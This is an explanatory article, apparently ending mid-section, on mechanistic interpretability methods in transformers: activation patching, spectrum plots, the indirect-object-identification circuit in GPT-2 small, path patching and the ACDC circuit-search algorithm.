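# Activation patching and spectrum plots: locating and characterising circuits in a transformer

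## Transformers, circuits and what each method measures

Activation patching and spectrum plots are two ways of studying how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns its input into its output. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation (one of the internal vectors it computes), inserts it into a run on a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. A spectrum plot shows the singular values or eigenvalues of a matrix, which show how many independent directions the matrix uses and how strongly it uses each. The matrix may contain some of the model's weights or activations recorded over many inputs. Making the plot doesn't involve changing the model's computation.

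Activation patching and spectrum plots both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines as the study of the mechanisms that let a neural network generalise. Developers design the training process but don't set the weights themselves, so researchers have to work out afterwards what algorithm the network has learned. They usually do this by splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess.

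### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still use it as a test case. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

At every token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. Heads and MLP layers read this vector and add their own output to it. The stream at position i is therefore an exact sum, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, sets out:

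xᵢ = token embedding + position embedding + the outputs at position i of all earlier heads and MLP layers

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits. Because the stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, a researcher can split the input of any head into pieces, each from a known component. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, in which an early layer can write information into some directions of the 768-dimensional space and a much later layer can read it. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special meaning, and it makes more sense to look for directions. Layer normalisation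 complicates the analysis because it rescales the stream before each read. Most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that differs from input to input remains.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. Each has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output (Q, K, V and O). Q, K and V each map the 768 dimensions of the stream down to 64, the width of the head, and O maps 64 dimensions back up to 768. Elhage and colleagues showed that only two products of these matrices matter for what the head does:

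QK matrix = QᵀK
OV matrix = OV

The QK matrix determines where the head attends. For a destination position i and a source position j, the head computes the score xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ, and a softmax converts the scores for all available sources into weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from those sources. The head's output at position i is the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ. Both matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each is a product that passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck. Through its OV matrix, a head can therefore read from at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream and write to at most 64.

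The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, four times the width of the stream) measures the stream along one direction, applies a nonlinear function to the result and writes the output along another direction. Multiplying the weight matrices of two attention heads shows how one feeds the other, but the nonlinearity prevents multiplying through an MLP in the same way. Much of the work on circuits has therefore concentrated on attention heads, even though MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

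Some behaviours need two heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found the best-known case in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. If the text contains "John went", a previous token head in the first layer attends from "went" to "John" and writes into the residual stream at "went" that the preceding token was "John". An induction head in the second layer builds its keys from that information. When "John" appears again, the query at that position matches the key at "went", so the induction head attends to "went" and raises the score of "went" as the next token. The two heads thus continue a sequence that has already occurred once, even if it consists of random tokens that ordinary word statistics can't predict.

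### Circuits and the IOI example

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a model that together carry out a given behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph, with heads and other components as nodes and the routes between them as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for the behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by ablation, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over comparable sentences and checking whether the model can still do the task.

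Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the model scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent study of the same model, reports 79.7% accuracy, presumably on a stricter count than a comparison of two names. The circuit Wang and colleagues traced contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Heads are labelled by layer and then head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

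| Class | Heads | Position where it acts | Where it mainly attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and", after the first "John" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
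| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | varies from head to head |

At "and", the previous token heads attend one step back and record that "John" came before. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to "and" because the record there matches. Both groups then write much the same information into the stream, namely that this name has already occurred and where. They mostly pass on the position rather than the name. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with an altered position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the name but kept the position, it was under 8%.

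The four S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence. They attend from the final "to" back to the second "John", and their output changes the queries of the name mover heads so that these attend less to "John", which would otherwise be a candidate alongside "Mary". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit. One part of the signal identifies the name to avoid and another identifies the position to avoid, and the position part has the larger effect.

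The negative name movers attend to the same place as the name movers but lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits the loss when it is wrong. They discovered the backup name movers by accident, when ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They suspect that dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, made the model robust to such damage, but they did not test this.

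The IOI circuit on its own keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is strong evidence that it contains most of what matters, but it is probably incomplete. A worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer after the first does little harm, but removing all of them after the first turns the logit difference negative. Which heads belong to each class also depends on thresholds. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) replaced head 0.10 with 0.5 when they recomputed the duplicate token scores in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Sharkey and colleagues warn that single heads often do several unrelated jobs, so a head's class in the IOI circuit may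 not describe what it does outside this task.

### Singular values, eigenvalues and spectrum plots

A weight matrix takes in one vector and produces another. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple channels:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each channel measures how much of the input lies along its input direction v, multiplies that amount by σ and writes the result along its output direction u. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. The channels' gains σ are the singular values, which are never negative and are by convention listed from largest to smallest. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero singular values.

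Eigenvalues describe what a square matrix does to directions that it maps onto themselves:

Mv = λv

Here v is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the matrix stretches or shrinks v. If λ is negative, the matrix also reverses v's direction. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the matrix rotates vectors within some plane. Eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other, which makes them harder to interpret than singular directions.

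A head's singular values and eigenvalues can be completely different. Suppose a head has only one channel, which reads along v and writes along u with a gain of 5. Its one nonzero singular value is 5 whatever the two directions are. Its eigenvalue is 5 times the cosine of the angle between u and v, so it is 5 if the head writes in the same direction it reads, zero if it writes at right angles to it, and −5 if it writes in the opposite direction. Singular values thus measure how strongly a head transmits, while eigenvalues also depend on how the direction it writes compares with the direction it reads. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a diagram of connections between heads because their software had reordered the matrices in a product. That shortcut is valid for eigenvalues, but the diagram showed a quantity that depends on singular values. The corrected diagram showed more connections.

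"Spectrum plot" can refer to several kinds of figure. The most common is probably a curve that plots a matrix's singular values against their rank, from largest to smallest. The curve shows how evenly the matrix's strength is spread across channels, and a steep fall means that a few channels account for most of it.

An eigenvalue plot shows each eigenvalue as a point in the complex plane, with its real part on the horizontal axis and its imaginary part on the vertical. For a random matrix, we expect a cloud with as many points to the left of zero as to the right. Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of many trained heads are mostly positive, which they take as a sign of copying.

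A histogram of squared singular values drops the ordering and counts how many values fall into each range. The values are squared because the squares add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so each square is one channel's share of that total. If the matrix is a table of activations with the average subtracted, the squares are proportional to the variances along each direction that principal component analysis computes. The histogram also makes it easy to compare a trained matrix with a random one of the same size.

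### What the evidence is about

Patching gives evidence about what a model uses to distinguish two particular prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works through a case where the clean prompt has "John gave the bag to" in its second half and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to". Patching the residual stream shows that the information determining the answer sits at the second name in the early layers and moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. The experiment does not show how the model predicts that a name comes next, since that is true of both prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general point that patching results do not support claims about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used.

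A weight spectrum needs no prompts and describes what a component could do on any input. Wang describes his weight-based map of GPT-2 small and other models as showing the channels that the weights permit, not the traffic on a particular corpus. This is useful for studying the backup name movers, which do little on an ordinary IOI prompt and so look minor when heads are patched one at a time. Yamagiwa and colleagues used weights alone to measure how much the directions that one head writes overlap with those that another reads. S-inhibition head 8.10 scored highly with name mover 9.6 and with backup heads 10.1 and 10.6.

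But what a head can do doesn't show how a circuit uses it. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 match and copy on random repeated text, as induction heads should, but this behaviour doesn't show that their output in the IOI circuit serves as a pointer to the first "John". Weights can also contain strong connections that seem meaningless. *Circuit Insights*, a 2025 paper on reading connections between learned features from weights, examines a feature that responds to the word "all". One of its strong weight connections, to a feature in the first layer, also appeared in the circuit for an actual prompt, which suggests that strong connections tend to hold across contexts. Yet the tokens with the strongest direct connections to the feature included "Penh" and "Gaulle", which have nothing to do with "all".

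Like patching, an activation spectrum depends on the inputs, but it involves no intervention. Researchers record a component's activations over a sample of text, stack them into a matrix and compute its singular values, which show how many directions the activations varied along and by how much. A large singular value doesn't mean that any later component reads that direction, and a direction that matters to the output may barely vary in the sample and so hardly show in the spectrum. *Weight Oracles* (2026) raises a related objection to activation-based methods in general, that they cannot reveal a hidden behaviour unless the researcher already knows which inputs to try.

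## Activation patching: swapping activations between two runs

### Three runs and a heatmap

Activation patching uses two prompts that a model completes differently. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, takes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". To find out where the model processes the landmark, a researcher can treat the first as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted prompt, and then run the model three times:

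1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Every later computation that depends on this activation then changes too.

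If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation contains information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later parts of the model use it.

One patched run tests one activation, so researchers repeat the third step for each activation they want to test. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 12 × 15 = 180 patched runs. Patching each head's output at all positions at once takes 144 runs, and patching each head at each position separately takes 2,160. Researchers plot the results as a heatmap, for example with layers on one axis and token positions on the other, and colour each cell by how far that patch moved the output. Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that every position has a counterpart. Researchers usually average over many prompt pairs because a single pair may be atypical. Heimersheim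 and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving on to smaller components once the heatmap has narrowed down the region.

To compare patches, researchers usually normalise the effect, with LD standing for the logit difference:

normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −3.0 in the corrupted run and 0.6 in the patched run. The effect is (0.6 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 3.6 / 6.0 = 0.6, so the patch closes 60% of the gap. A patch with no effect scores 0 and a patch that fully restores the clean result scores 1. Scores can fall outside this range. A patch that lowers the logit difference to −3.6 scores −0.1, which suggests the component pushes the output away from the right answer. The scores in a heatmap don't have to add up to 1. If the same information stays at one position for five layers,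 patching the residual stream there can score close to 1 in all five.

When the two prompts mirror each other, as in this example, a score near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the patch restored anything. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the two answers apart would bring the logit difference to 0, which also scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also looking at each answer's logit separately.

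The method grew out of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. In activation patching, the change of prompt is the treatment and the activation is the intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues applied the idea to gender bias in language models in 2020, using prompt pairs that differed in a single pronoun. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced a variant called causal tracing to study how models recall facts. They added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored clean activations in several neighbouring layers at once. The largest effects came from early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name "causal tracing" because some later papers use it for any patch from a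 clean run into a corrupted one.

### Noising and denoising

Denoising, the method described above, inserts a clean activation into a run on the corrupted prompt. It tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give very different results. In their example, heads A and B both feed a component C, which drives the output. C may need both heads (AND) or either one (OR).

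| Patch | C needs A AND B | C needs A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: restore A alone | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour returns |
| Noising: corrupt A alone | Behaviour breaks | No effect, because B still works |

Denoising heads one at a time therefore misses both heads of an AND pair, and noising them one at a time misses both heads of an OR pair. *PatchLens* states that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. This doesn't follow in the AND case, because the patched head may have carried the information but also needed the other head's clean activation to change the output.

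Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising picks out the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its activation from the clean run already reflects the clean embeddings and head output. Denoising can thus restore a behaviour by patching only a cross-section of the circuit, and may miss the components upstream of it.

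Real heads fall between pure AND and pure OR. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far the two directions differ for each head:

denoising effect = LD (corrupted run with the clean head) − LD (corrupted run)
noising effect = LD (clean run) − LD (clean run with the corrupted head)
interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

If a head adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, its noising and denoising effects are equal and the interaction is zero. The interaction is positive for an AND pair and negative for an OR pair. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt ("Alice and Bob … Charlie"), name mover 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575. Its noising effect is only 0.294, ranking 12th. The head's output makes a large difference in the corrupted run because nothing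 else there favours "Mary". In the clean run, the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss when the head is noised.

The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but their denoising effects are close to zero. Restoring one of these heads brings back the signal that the first name has been repeated, which presumably steers the name movers towards the second name. But the second name is now "Bob", so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. Ranking heads by denoising alone would therefore leave out the ones that detect the repetition. The most effective name mover would be well down the list if only noising were used.

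Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in everything that bypasses the head) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

The two changes are the differences between the clean and the corrupted run, and the curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. When the prompts are similar, both changes are small, so the two directions should give nearly the same ranking. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between them is 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, and 0.919 for IOI prompts with the two names swapped. It falls to 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names. It is only 0.15 on the same prompts in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL when the task is to complete a year with a later one. Vig and colleagues assumed there was no interaction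 because the two directions roughly agreed in their data. Their prompts differed by a single pronoun, so we should expect that agreement, and it doesn't justify the assumption for other prompts.

Most searches for circuits use noising and so tend to miss parts of OR structures. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both noising and denoising on the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. On the IOI task, the OR groups joined heads with the same function almost without exception, while the AND groups typically joined heads with different functions. We would expect this if OR groups consist of substitutes and AND groups consist of successive or complementary steps.

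Removing a circuit found using both directions damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising, so the combined search seems to miss less. But when run on its own, the combined circuit reproduced the model's output no better than the noising circuit did. The classification also depends on both searches returning about the same number of connections, since a much larger noising circuit would make additive connections look like AND connections. A positive interaction doesn't always indicate an AND, either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found positive interactions for the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer.

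### How the prompt pair decides what patching can find

Patching only detects components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching against a prompt about the Louvre locates the processing of the landmark, and patching against the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language. The IOI sentence "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary" in second position, also allows several contrasts:

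| Corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now "John", in first position | The answer's identity and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now "John", still in second position | The answer's identity |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and no name occurs twice | All of the above |

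*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, used three corrupted versions of the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". One replaced the word with "ada", one replaced the letter with "p", and one did both. The right answer changes from 1 to 2 in the first two versions and to 0 in the third. But only the first two separate the model's processing of the word from its processing of the letter.

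The choice of which names to corrupt can greatly change which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, denoised every head of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the second "John", they found most of the S-inhibition heads but missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0 with every metric and corruption method. When they instead corrupted only the first "John" and "Mary", they no longer detected the S-inhibition heads, but found all three name movers with five of the six combinations of method and metric.

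Their explanation is that each corruption traces different information. Replacing the second "John" changes which name is the answer and where it is, which the S-inhibition heads help determine. Replacing the first two names changes the names that the name movers copy. The AND structure probably matters too, because restoring an S-inhibition head can direct the name movers to the right position, but the clean name is no longer there to copy. The detection threshold may also have contributed, because a few heads with very large effects raise the standard deviation, making it harder for other heads to pass.

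Prompt pairs that look similar can give different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when noising uses three unrelated names. But Zhang and Nanda detected head 5.5 when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". This is probably because swapping the two names throughout the sentence keeps the answer in the same position. The induction heads mainly pass on position, so they would have no difference to pass on.

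*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that rephrasing the same input can yield a substantially different circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens in turn where the task allows it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow contrasts to find a circuit and a wide range of prompts to check it, so that everything the circuit is supposed to track varies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds two controls: testing on families of prompts not used to find the circuit, and patching in unrelated activations, which should not restore the behaviour.

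### Backup heads

Backup heads resemble the OR case, except that they may do little until another head fails. Noising a name mover can activate them, as ablating it does, and the measured effect is then the name mover's contribution minus whatever the backups add. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would show an effect of 0.3. It would still be visible on most heatmaps, but it could rank below a less important head that has no backup.

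Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that these four rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. To see which heads compensate for others, they ablated the name movers before noising the backups. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the effect of head 11.2, which normally hurts performance, changed from −0.36 to 0.24. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so these three seem to work alongside the name movers all the time, and calling them backups may be misleading.

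Interactions between groups of heads also make it harder to judge a whole circuit. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is working, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because they then push the output towards the wrong name. Scores for single heads can't reveal this interaction. Patching groups can, but there are too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers need some prior idea of which heads belong together.

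### How to corrupt the prompt

Zhang and Nanda carried out what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic comparison of the choices involved in activation patching. They first compared two ways of producing the corrupted run. Gaussian noise, the method of Meng and colleagues, adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Token replacement replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

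The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak barely stood out. The noise peaks were 2 to 5 times higher than the replacement peaks across different numbers of restored layers. The evidence that facts are concentrated in a few middle MLP layers therefore depends partly on how the researcher corrupts the prompt.

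Based on evidence from the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", their attention shifts to "John" in the same way. With noise on the second "John", they divide their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brings the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 under replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. Noise also makes duplicate token head 0.10, which normally helps, look harmful. This head reads the noised embeddings almost directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappears.

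These results are good evidence that noise disturbs the IOI circuit, but they don't establish that it inflated the peak for factual recall, and Zhang and Nanda explicitly don't claim that it did. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement produced a concentration up to 4 times sharper than noise did. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, the two methods agreed on few heads besides 7.10 and 9.1, and the noise results looked erratic. If the noise is even slightly weaker than the level Meng and colleagues used, the model may still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

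Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise only where no comparable token of the same length exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer using activations from a real corrupted prompt to setting them to zero or to their average. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and both forms of ablation remove everything the activation contains, including information unrelated to the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that zeros, averages and activations from other prompts may lead to different circuits for the same model and task.

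### How to measure the effect

Apart from the final normalisation, each component adds a certain amount to each logit, so a head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name changes the logit difference by 1 whatever the other heads do. Its effect on the probability of the right answer, however, depends on the other logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

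Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that harm performance. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in IOI prompts, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by only 0.022 and was missed. When they corrupted the prompts with noise instead, the probability of "Mary" was 0.13, which left enough room to detect the head. When they used three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005 and neither of the two negative name movers was detected. Both were detected using the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

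The metric can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP layers at each token of the subject. The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. In their arithmetic experiments, they tried a metric from Stolfo and colleagues (2023) that divides the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted-run probability is usually tiny under token replacement, and dividing by it produced an extremely sharp peak.

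Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. It also cancels out components that raise both names equally, such as a head that merely makes names more likely. But it can rise because the wrong answer has lost ground, even if the right one has gained none. Other metrics are useful in particular cases:

- The logarithm of the right answer's probability is sensitive to small changes at low probabilities, but it levels off once the model is nearly certain and can't separate heads that favour "Mary" from heads that favour names in general.
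- Accuracy and rank register a change only when the right answer overtakes another one. They can miss a head that contributes substantially, or give all the credit to the one that happens to tip the balance. They are better suited to checking a finished circuit.
- KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run. It counts every deviation, including changes that have nothing to do with the task.

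Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the patched run is complete, and relying most on the logit difference when the metrics disagree.

### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored a sliding window of neighbouring MLP layers, so each point on their curves shows the joint effect of a group. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects over the same window. Patching the window jointly usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum, although the two curves should match if layers acted independently. In the original setting, with Gaussian noise and probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

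They propose two explanations but didn't test either. Restoring a window of layers may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them, or the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, such as strongly raising the logit of the right answer. Using probability as the metric may have widened the gap in this setting, because probability responds nonlinearly to the logits even if the layers' contributions to them simply add up. But the gap also appeared with the logit difference, so the metric is unlikely to be the whole cause. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small. A peak from a window is evidence about the whole group of layers, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the middle layer.

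### Checks on larger and newer models

The concern about unnatural states applies to patching in general, because a patched run combines a clean activation with a corrupted context, a combination that perhaps no real prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations outside the range that a model naturally produces. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. In the worst case, though, the activation could switch on a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and the patch would produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

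Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu and Chen could tell exactly which patches relied on them. Checking whether a patched activation looked unusual was a poor way to identify the misleading successes. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance. A better test restricted later neurons to the values they take on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared.

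In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal neuron activity by this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement, but only when the patch replaced a trained subspace that had to avoid the directions known to carry the answer. Replacing whole activations therefore seems fairly safe from this problem, at least for simple tasks in models of this size. The test does not reliably detect cases where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, so the real share may be higher.

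Results still depend on the choice of method in newer models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) looked for the year-completion circuit in a Llama-Instruct model. Changing both the replacement activations and the way of combining scores across prompts gave a circuit that shared few connections with the median circuit. The number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit was 0.086. The study used a gradient-based approximation to patching, which may account for some of the instability, so it doesn't show how much exact patching would vary. It does suggest that a circuit found with one configuration of an automated search should be checked against circuits found with other configurations.

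Suitable prompt pairs are also harder to find for the behaviours people care about in larger models. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives instruction following as an example. Changing the instruction may change the whole task, and the logits of one or two tokens are weak evidence of whether the model has understood an instruction and kept to it over a long answer. The paper also distinguishes where a signal takes effect from where it originates. Activation patching can highlight a component that only passes on or combines information produced by the weights of an earlier component.

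## Patching connections and searching a whole model

### Path patching

Patching a head's output shows how much that output matters, but not which later components use it. Any later head can read the output through its queries, keys or values, and later MLP layers and the unembedding matrix read it too. If noising S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference, a heatmap can't show whether the head changes where the name movers attend, changes what they copy, or affects the logits directly.

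A head's effects through different paths can also oppose each other. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the S-inhibition heads through both their values and their keys, and that these two paths have opposite effects on the logit difference. Patching either head's whole output shows only the net effect.

Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only what one component (the receiver) gets from another (the sender). To test the route from head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9, a researcher would proceed as follows:

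1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the corrupted output of head 8.6. Hold all other heads at their clean outputs, but recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation. Record the queries that head 9.9 would compute from this input.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, with head 8.6 back to normal, and overwrite only the queries of head 9.9 with the recorded ones. Let everything downstream respond, and measure the logit difference.

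Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so an effect that Wang and colleagues call direct may still depend on an MLP layer between the two heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. With the logits as the receiver, large drops in the logit difference identified the three name movers. The paper then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries. It left out the values, which seemed simply to copy names, and the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about the task. This search identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths from all four into the name movers' queries at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less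 to "Mary". This is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers' attention, which patching their whole output could not have shown.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the technique to any number of paths, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. Testing every path is hard because there are so many. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each receiving head has three inputs, so there are 28,512 connections between heads alone. Wang and colleagues kept the work manageable by following only the strongest routes, but they had to choose the next receiver by hand at every step.

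### Automated search with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection, or edge, in place and goes through the components from the output back to the input. For each edge into a component, it replaces what the component receives along that edge with the value from the corrupted run. It then removes the edge permanently if

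KL(circuit without the edge) − KL(circuit with the edge) < τ

Here KL is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a lower threshold gives a larger circuit. With τ = 0.05, ACDC would drop an edge whose removal raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.22, but keep one whose removal raised it to 0.30.

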